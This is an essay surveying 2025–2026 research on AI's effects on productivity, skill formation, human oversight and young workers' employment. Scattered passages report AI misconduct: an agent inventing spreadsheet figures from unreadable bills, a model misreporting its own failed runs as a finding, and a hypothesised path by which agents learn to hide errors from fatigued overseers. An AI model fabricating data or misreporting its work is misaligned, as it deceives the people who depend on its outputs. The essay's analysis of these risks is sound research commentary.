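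However, AI doesn't always help the weakest most. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with AI or with traditional materials. AI improved performance on average, but people who were bad at questioning it and checking its answers gained little or did worse. Grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who would gain. Giving people maps of the main concepts made the results more even, so some of the inequality came from how they worked rather than from fixed ability.

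In Acemoglu and colleagues' terms, the customer service assistants look like expertise-levelling technology, which helps newcomers but can hurt experienced staff.

### Programmers before and after agents

Programmers have taken part in more of these trials than almost anyone else. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites a laboratory experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a small task 55.8 percent faster. It also cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which those with AI assistance completed 26 percent more tasks. As in customer service, less experienced workers gained the most.

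In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) doubted that such figures would carry over to difficult work. The laboratory task was to write a very basic web server, which AI models had probably seen many times in training. Developers at a company can also complete more tasks by dividing the same work into smaller pieces.

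Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each taking about two hours, and the researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI for each one. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

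In the trial, tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut task time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of almost 40 percent. Becker and colleagues warned that the result applied to experienced people working on large projects with strict standards, and that later models might well speed up the same developers.

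In February, METR (2026) reported on a new experiment that began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, though the true figure could be anything from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less time, and the true difference could also be zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer avoided any that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI probably saved the most time. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents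 at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 and that its estimates are too low, but it calls the data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

People's own estimates are much higher. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave lower figures than any other group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

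*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelance professionals with four sets of agents on 16 office tasks, such as analysing data and designing a web page. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88 percent less time than people. People charged about $25 per task on average, while the two agents for which the researchers estimated costs came to about $1 and $2.40. But the agents succeeded 32.5 to 49.5 percent less often. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so.

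Those agents had many faults, but they cost at most a tenth as much as people, and a firm might accept worse work at that price.

Wang and colleagues also compared professionals who used AI in different ways. Those who used it for a single step, such as finding ideas for a logo, worked 24 percent faster than people without AI. Those who handed over the whole task took 18 percent longer, because they had to check and repair the results. This supports O'Reilly's advice, but it rests on very few people. About a quarter of the 48 professionals used AI, and a quarter of those, or about three people, handed over the whole task. The professionals also chose their own methods, and Wang and colleagues suspect that those who knew less about the task were more likely to hand over all of it.

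### Whether people learn while using AI

A tool can improve people's work while they have it and leave them less able to work without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes performance, which any record of finished work can show, from learning, which researchers can measure only by taking the tool away. The difference matters to O'Reilly's case because people who direct and judge AI need skill that they must first acquire.

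Bastani and colleagues ran a trial in Turkish high schools in which some pupils practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 and others with a version that gave hints designed by teachers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools called Trio. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn a technical subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had students build a small game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only brief, general examples. All four trials assigned people at random.

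| Trial | People and model | With AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary version | About 1,000 pupils across the trial, GPT-4 | Practice scores up 48% | Exam scores down 17% |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints | Same trial, GPT-4 | Practice scores up 127% | No detectable difference in exam scores |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, GPT-4o | No significant time saving | Quiz scores down 4.15 points out of 27 |
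| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates, GPT-4o | Little change in essay quality | Test scores up 6.7 percentage points, and 5.1 a week later |
| Balepur and colleagues, agent against chatbot | 54 students, GPT-4.1 | Agent group's game more accurate | Agent group's understanding lower by more than 0.8 standard deviations |

The school trial is the best evidence that design matters, because the pupils did not choose which version to use. Fan, who reports the figures, points out that the researchers changed only the instructions and limits around the model, which any company could do. But the better design only avoided harm. Pupils given hints more than doubled their practice scores, yet on average they did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised without AI.

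Shen and Tamkin describe their result as a fall of 17 percent, although 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percent. Programmers without AI made more errors and had to fix them, which probably helped them learn, since quiz scores differed most on questions about finding errors. The researchers watched recordings of how people used AI and sorted 24 of them into six groups.

| Use of AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
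|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts learned much more than those who had AI write everything, and took only two and a half minutes longer. If asking questions caused the difference, programmers could keep most of the speed and lose little of the learning. But the people who asked may have been more able or curious to begin with, and two people scoring 86 percent is weak evidence.

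Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, found that AI helped people learn overall. The average gain was about a third of a question on a five-question test. Students with AI also cheated more on the first test, which the researchers estimate could explain up to a third of the gain. But the students who had used AI still did better in a second session a week later, when nobody had it. They had spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching.

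The way people used AI may explain some of the disagreement. About half of the undergraduates with AI mainly asked it for explanations, and their gains lasted better than those of students who had it write the essay. But 21 of the 25 programmers whose recordings Shen and Tamkin examined also asked for explanations, so the way people used AI can't be the whole reason. Perhaps people can learn facts about gene editing from a good explanation but need practice to learn how to fix a program.

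Balepur and colleagues come closest to comparing an AI worker with a tool, because they tested an agent that could do the programming and a chatbot that could not. With the agent, novices produced code as accurate as that of more skilled students, but they understood less of it. When all the students had to extend their games without the agent, those who had used it did slightly better because they started with better code. After the researchers adjusted for this, the agent users did worse than the others. The students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use.

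The problem persists with more capable models. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved 15 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 for the first 12. They could type "answer?" and receive a solution. On the last three problems, which they had to solve alone, they did worse and gave up more quickly than people who had no AI at any point.

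Not every study finds harm. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers who read unfamiliar code with AI's help understood it as well as those who read it without, with average scores of 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4, though the quiz may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Those with AI also reacted 11 percent more slowly to a signal during the task, a sign that they were working harder, although they did not report more effort. By contrast, in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), only 48 percent of students who had just written code with AI could accurately recall a line of it, compared with 85 percent of those who had written code without AI.

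### Losing a skill and never gaining it

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes the risk to experts, who may stop practising and get worse ("deskilling"), from the risk to novices, who may never become skilled ("never-skilling"). The trials in mathematics and programming mostly concern novices, or experienced people learning something new.

The best-known evidence on experts comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied their detection rates after AI became routine in their work. Contractor and Reyes describe the results as consistent with deskilling. The study was observational, not randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might also explain the results. They are still worrying, because a doctor who has become worse at spotting problems is also worse at noticing when the AI has missed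 one. The pilots of Flight 447 had the same problem when the autopilot switched off.

Using AI can also build skill. Contractor and Reyes cite Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's finding that the customer service assistant helped staff learn. Staff who read good suggestions all day may learn how to handle complaints, much as they would from a colleague.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers 10,419 competitive programmers on the website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, a larger group and a longer period than in any of the trials. Programmers who showed signs of relying on AI improved more slowly, except those linked to two elite contests. Strong programmers may use AI to practise harder problems while others use it to avoid practice. Alternatively, people who were already improving quickly may have been more likely to reach those contests. Because nobody assigned AI use at random, the records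 can't separate the two explanations.

### What short trials leave out

None of these trials shows what AI does to jobs or wages. They compare people who already have work, at pay their employer set before introducing the AI, and they usually end before employers change how many people they hire. If an AI assistant helps customer service staff resolve 15 percent more problems, the company might use the extra time to answer customers faster or employ fewer people.

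If Tool A from the earlier example raises output per hour by 15 percent and the price falls to match, total hours fall by about 7 percent when the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 and rise by 15 percent when it is 2. A trial that finds a 15 percent gain is compatible with either outcome. Customer service may be closer to the case where hours fall, because people contact a company when something has gone wrong, and few will do so more often just because each answer costs the company less.

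Wages are even harder to infer. A novice who becomes 34 percent more productive might expect a pay rise, but every other novice can use the same assistant, and the company can now fill experienced workers' jobs with less-trained people. A trial that gives AI to half of the staff can't measure the effect on pay, because both halves work in the same labour market. If pay for experienced staff falls, it falls in both groups, so comparing them would show little difference.

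The learning trials are similarly limited because they last from under an hour to a few months, while an electrician spends four years as an apprentice. A firm gains at once if its trainees finish more work with AI, but it may not discover for years that they can't find a fault without it. By then some of them will work for other firms, so the employer who saved the time will not bear all of the loss. To measure these long-term effects, researchers would have to give AI to some whole firms or training programmes and not to others, then follow people's skills and pay for years. A control group would be hard to find, since many developers now refuse to work without AI for even a few hours.

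## Records of what deployed AI does with and without people

Researchers can study what people ask AI to do even without a control group. Since 2025, Anthropic has published one record of these requests, the Anthropic Economic Index. The company samples people's exchanges with Claude, removes identifying details and has Claude answer a set of questions about each one (Anthropic, January 2026). It uses the answers to classify the exchanges as automation or augmentation.

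### How the index sorts requests

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic classifies an exchange as automation when the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. It classifies an exchange as augmentation when the user learns something, works through a task with Claude or gets feedback from it.

| Group | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | "Translate this document" |
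| Automation | Feedback loop | A user asks Claude to edit an email, then to make it more casual |
| Augmentation | Learning | An electrician asks how a type of circuit breaker works |
| Augmentation | Iteration | An electrician and Claude redraft a difficult quotation together |
| Augmentation | Feedback on the user's work | An electrician writes a quotation and asks Claude to look for mistakes |

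The translation and the email are Anthropic's own examples. The email shows that the boundary is blurry, since asking for a more casual version is not very different from redrafting a quotation together. The index's category of automation is also much broader than the definition of an AI worker. Someone who has Claude translate a letter, reads the result and sends it under their own name is using a tool, but the index counts the request as automation.

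Anthropic reports chat use separately from use of its programming interface (API), which lets a company's software send requests to Claude without anyone typing into a chat window.

| Report | Chat | Business use through the API |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About 50% automation | 77% automation |
| January 2026 (November 2025 data) | 52% augmentation | Automation still dominant |
| March 2026 (February 2026 data) | 53% augmentation | Augmentation up slightly, automation down sharply |
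| June 2026 | No overall split in the main text | No overall split in the main text |

Chat has therefore stayed close to an even split between automation and augmentation. Businesses automate far more, as Anthropic found when it first examined the API in September 2025. The later fall in API automation is hard to interpret. If augmentation rose only slightly, as Anthropic reported in March 2026, many requests must have moved out of both categories. The marketing news site PPC Land, which also gives the chat figures for November and February, attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified. The fall is poor evidence that companies have put people back into the process.

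### What a record of requests leaves out

The index records how people make requests, not how those requests affect anyone's job. A café owner who has Claude translate a menu counts as automating the work, but may never have intended to pay a translator, in which case nobody lost work. A marketing manager who spends an afternoon revising brochures with Claude counts as augmented, even if the company has just dismissed its copywriter. To track jobs, economists have to match the index to other data, such as payroll records.

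The index also cannot show whether the electrician's quotation software is a tool or an AI worker, because the software can send Claude the same request whether or not anybody checks the quotation afterwards.

A steady share of conversations can hide a large change in how much work people hand over, because a two-minute translation and an hours-long programming session each count as one conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer capture how people use Claude because long sessions with agents have become so common.

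The June report also rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), a measure Anthropic introduced in its January report. Sessions in Claude Code, a programming agent that people also use for other work, scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. About two-thirds of that difference arose because people left more to Claude on the same kinds of task, and the rest because they asked for different things. When people wrote a blog post, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

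Better models explain only part of this. Among sessions using Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, and Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This somewhat supports the view that builders can influence whether AI acts as a tool. But users were not randomly assigned to Claude Code, so the difference may arise because people who want to hand over a whole task choose it.

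People seem to stay more involved in better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the lowest-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. Anthropic thinks this looks more like augmentation than displacement. Anthropic may be right, but a long conversation can also mean that the AI kept getting things wrong.

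Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their use of Claude. Those who automated most were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding another job. Of all respondents, 57 percent said AI had made their skills more valuable, and those who automated most were more likely to say so. The survey did not cover translators or copywriters who lost work to AI and don't use Claude. It also relied on people's own judgement, which can be unreliable: developers in METR's 2025 trial wrongly believed that AI was speeding them up.

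### How long AI can work alone

O'Reilly wrote in November 2025 that full autonomy was "some ways off", even for code. METR tracks this with a measure it calls the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with 50 percent success. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer four hours, its horizon is four hours, no matter how quickly the model works.

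In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for publicly available models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would have grown tenfold in the year since O'Reilly's essay, so "some ways off" now looks wrong for well-specified programming.

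The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, enough to turn 27 hours into 12 or 62. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician Fithian (2026), found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so the recent gains are more impressive than the early ones.

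A 50 percent success rate is of limited use to an employer who can't tell which half failed. Success also depends on whether a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

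Figures from real work are lower. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That implies a 50 percent horizon of perhaps two or three hours, around a tenth of METR's 27. Results varied widely by task. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

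The writer Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap widens when the required success rate is higher. He calculates that at 80 percent success, extrapolations from METR's data give horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. But the companies and METR don't measure the same thing, and real work includes vague or impossible requests, which lower the AI's score. Naam's figures don't show that METR is wrong about the tasks it tested, but they are a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 27-hour horizon can be left alone for three working days.

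### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to automate its own jobs. It gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. Hong (November 2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 percent of the requirements on average and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

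*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot experiment that shows what the missing requirements can involve. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

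The score is a poor guide to how far away automation is. If a task has 20 independent requirements, a model that meets each one 82 percent of the time will meet all 20 only about 2 percent of the time. At 97 percent per requirement, it will meet all 20 about 54 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, about 82 percent. Real requirements are neither independent nor equally hard, but the arithmetic shows how a model can fail nearly every task for a long time and then pass most of them after a fairly small improvement.

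"None on any task" also leaves out a task that Epoch had already dropped, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that AI can do, people will always look indispensable on the tasks that remain.

Hong and colleagues argue that when a model scores 65 percent, a person must still find and fix every mistake, and that this may explain why AI has had less economic effect than its benchmark scores suggest. Their standard is demanding, and some firms would accept worse work at a much lower price. But for a research group that sells accurate work, these models are still tools rather than replacements for people.

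### Research that AI leads

AI companies have gone further than Epoch in handing their own work to AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, which is close to the definition of an AI worker.

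The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, describes how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26 percent of its internal AI research and development work. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. In at least 90 percent of the work, AI collaborated with staff or played a larger role, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

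Claude was therefore rating Claude's contribution, which is a reason for caution, especially since Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Outsiders can't easily check the results. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, according to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

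OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Licklider gave people much the same role in 1960.

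O'Reilly's other claim, that AI does not initiate work, is thus still mostly right about goals, since AI did not decide what a company should work on in any of these records. The claim is much less accurate about the steps toward those goals. When a person gives Claude Code one instruction, the agent can begin dozens of smaller tasks itself, and a company's software can send requests through the API all night with nobody awake. As AI makes more of the decisions within a person's plan, knowing that a person started the work becomes a weaker guide to who did it.

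### Code written and work finished

OpenAI reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and contribute code faster and run more experiments. The computing bill for a top researcher's agents can reach $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. But OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind these measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

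Counts of code and experiments can mislead. AI can produce long programs almost as easily as short ones, and researchers may now run experiments they would once have skipped because the code was too much trouble to write.

In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 published in translation, Acemoglu writes that several studies found no significant rise in productivity at most firms that adopted AI. He adds that engineers often spend a lot of time debugging code that AI wrote.

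Suppose AI lets a firm write three times as much code, but the firm releases only one and a half times as much software. It then writes twice as much code per release as before. Some of the extra code may improve the releases in ways that a count of releases doesn't measure, and some may be waiting for a person to test it, approve it or decide whether anybody wants it.

These results suggest that AI now writes much of the code, while people still limit how much of it reaches customers. They also suggest that pressure to remove people will come from review backlogs. If a firm doubles its pull requests and still relies on human reviewers, unreviewed work piles up, and the easiest way to clear it is to review less carefully.

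### When supervision stops being direction

A system is a tool only if somebody really directs and judges it. Suppose a developer's agent asks for permission 200 times a day, and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking would take six hours and forty minutes a day, so the agent would save hardly any time. The developer will probably start approving requests after a glance, which leaves the agent deciding what to do even though a person still formally authorises every step.

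Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervisors normally stop paying attention because of how companies design agents. They call this "approval fatigue". A supervisor has to follow the agent's plan, its reasoning, the programs it runs and their results, and these arrive faster than anyone can read them. People also tend to accept a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. The paper cites experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

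Skill declines through lack of use. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has for the rare moments when it fails.

They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Companies use approvals and ratings to train and evaluate AI. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that write summaries like that, whether or not the work is sound. An agent that learned which mistakes people overlook could hide its failures among them.

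The evidence for these steps varies a lot in strength. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, not as something anyone has observed in a deployed agent. Much of the research on declining skill comes from aviation or from short studies of chatbots. Approval fatigue has better support. Managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment caught only 41 percent of planted errors even though they had nothing else to do for 20 minutes, which is consistent with such fatigue.

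The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs somebody to keep track of a plan while it is running. They could have added that quick approval is also a form of adaptation. A harder objection is that less checking may be sensible as AI improves. In the earlier example, a firm did better to stop checking reports once fewer than 1.25 percent contained an error. But a firm can calculate that threshold only if it knows what share of errors its checkers catch. If it assumes they catch 80 percent when they catch only 40, it will take risks it did not intend to take.

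Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's work to measure directly whether its supervisor notices them. Firms could also have people record their own view before they see the agent's, rotate staff between assisted and unassisted work, and prevent anyone from giving an approval they would benefit from. Each of these measures takes up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Planted errors would also let employers monitor their staff more closely.

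Anthropic's figures show that people can inspect only a small share of what agents do at scale. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Sending people only the most serious cases is a reasonable use of their limited time, and engineers also watch their own agents. Still, the reviewers depend almost entirely on software to select what they see.

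### Acemoglu's 5 percent

Acemoglu expects much less replacement than these records might suggest. In his July 2026 essay, he restates an estimate from two years earlier that within ten years AI would replace no more than 5 percent of the work people do.

Acemoglu's estimate that AI would automate about 5 percent of the work in the US economy is the product of two guesses. He thought that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks amounting to about 20 percent of that work. He judged from the history of electricity, computers and computer vision that firms would actually automate about a quarter of those tasks within ten years. He expected this automation to add about 1.5 percent to GDP over the decade.

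He supports the second guess with speech recognition, which he has relied on since he injured his arms in 1997. The Dragon software he bought that year was already close to 95 percent accurate. He expected rapid progress, but more than two decades later the products on sale were only slightly better. Even a 1 percent error rate meant proofreading every email, because a single wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Epoch's results are similar, since a model can satisfy most of the requirements and a person still has to check all of its work. The comparison is imperfect because Dragon's progress stalled partly for business reasons. The company that acquired Dragon went bankrupt within months, and later owners turned to medical and business customers. Several rich companies now compete to sell AI agents, so one bankruptcy would not have the same effect.

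Acemoglu concedes that models have advanced far faster than he and many others expected. That mainly undermines his first guess, about how much work AI could do. If AI could do 40 percent of work and firms still automated a quarter of that, they would automate 10 percent of all work. If they automated half of what AI could do, the total would be 20 percent.

Anthropic's experience is also relevant to the second guess, since the share of research that Claude led rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. But Anthropic's staff build the AI, do most of their work on computers and need no persuading to use it. A hospital or a building firm would take much longer to make a similar shift, and much of its work is physical. The comparison also depends on what counts as replacement. If it means work that AI does with no human involvement, Anthropic's figure is still zero.

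The 5 percent figure could still turn out to be right for the economy as a whole, but only if adoption is slow and the last few errors are costly. The limits on what AI could do in 2024 no longer support it.

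## What employment and payroll records show

Payroll records would show it if AI had already replaced a large share of workers, and so far they do not. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million people. The paper's August 2026 revision follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

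The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how much of each occupation's work a language model could do. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, while home health aides are near the other end. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed group, a slowdown far short of mass displacement.

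### Fewer jobs for people in their early twenties

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. For every 100 jobs they held in November 2022, they held about 89 in June 2026 in the two most exposed groups and about 110 in the other three. Since 89 is 19 percent less than 110, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. The same calculation gave 15 percent with data up to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 percent.

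Earlier versions of the paper gave 13 percent, and later 16 percent, as their main result. Those figures came from a model that also adjusted for changes at each firm, so 13, 16 and 19 percent do not form a trend.

The gap is serious for new graduates but hardly affects total employment, because so few workers are this young. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, tracks a similar ADP sample every month. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in that sample, and a little over half of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. The missing jobs therefore come to less than 1 percent of all employment in the sample.

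Employers have made the change mostly by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Hiring has slowed across the American economy, and that alone might hurt exposed occupations more, because many require a degree and so hire most of their newcomers at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, and among people aged 18 to 21.

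Pay has moved much less than employment. Among people who stayed with the same firm, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations, but this was true at every age. Starting pay for young recruits is not clearly related to exposure. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs. Employers are also often reluctant to cut pay, so when a skill loses value, the first sign may be fewer job advertisements rather than lower pay.

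### Where AI substitutes and where it complements

The study's fifth finding bears most directly on O'Reilly's case. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies requests to Claude as automation or augmentation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who call augmentation "complementary" use, calculated how much of each the index recorded for every occupation. They then compared employment growth across more than 600 occupations, accounting for automation, complementary use and total use together.

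The table shows the change in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points, with each additional standard deviation of automation or complementary use. The first release of the index covers only Claude's consumer products. The later releases, which the researchers pooled, also include requests from companies' own software.

| Age | Automation, March 2025 release | Automation, later releases | Complementary use, March 2025 release | Complementary use, later releases |
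|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | −8.4 | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | −4.1 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | −1.8 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +1.4 |

The automation result is fairly robust. It is large for the youngest workers, shrinks steadily with age, and barely changes with the newer data. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern, because it would have to affect mainly young workers in the occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude.

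The result for complementary use is much weaker than the paper's headline suggests. Employment is "flat or rising" where people mostly use AI this way, but for workers under 41 the estimates are too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Only older workers seem to gain, and only slightly. In the March 2025 data, young people's employment grew unusually fast in the fifth of occupations with the highest share of complementary use, but the researchers call the pattern in the newer data "mixed". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) likewise reports no clear relationship between augmentation and young people's employment.

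The records support only the second half of the claim that tools keep human skill valuable while replacements make it less valuable. Young people have done worse where AI substitutes for them, but they have not clearly done better where it assists them. An experienced accountant who works through problems with Claude, for example, may become more valuable to a firm without the firm needing another junior.

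Even the stronger half could have cause and effect reversed. The index measures use in 2025 and 2026, after much of the fall in hiring. If a firm stops recruiting juniors for some other reason, its remaining staff may hand the juniors' old tasks to Claude, which would raise the automation share in that occupation. Records of use from before the decline could settle this, but the index did not exist then.

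### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI hurts a 23-year-old more than a 45-year-old in the same occupation because the two bring different kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach from textbooks, such as the wiring regulations an electrician learns for an exam. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as a sense of which fault to suspect first in an old building. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at replacing codified knowledge. New graduates have plenty of that but little tacit knowledge.

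To test the idea, the researchers had an OpenAI model score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for their reliance on codified knowledge and on tacit knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. The result for codified knowledge disappears after the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may only reflect that graduate jobs did badly. The result for tacit knowledge remains after the adjustment.

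If the explanation is right, it creates a problem for firms as well as graduates. People acquire tacit knowledge by doing the simpler work that AI now does, so a firm that hires fewer juniors today will have fewer experienced staff to direct AI and judge its output in ten years.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is causing these changes. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms, leave out computer occupations, or adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022.

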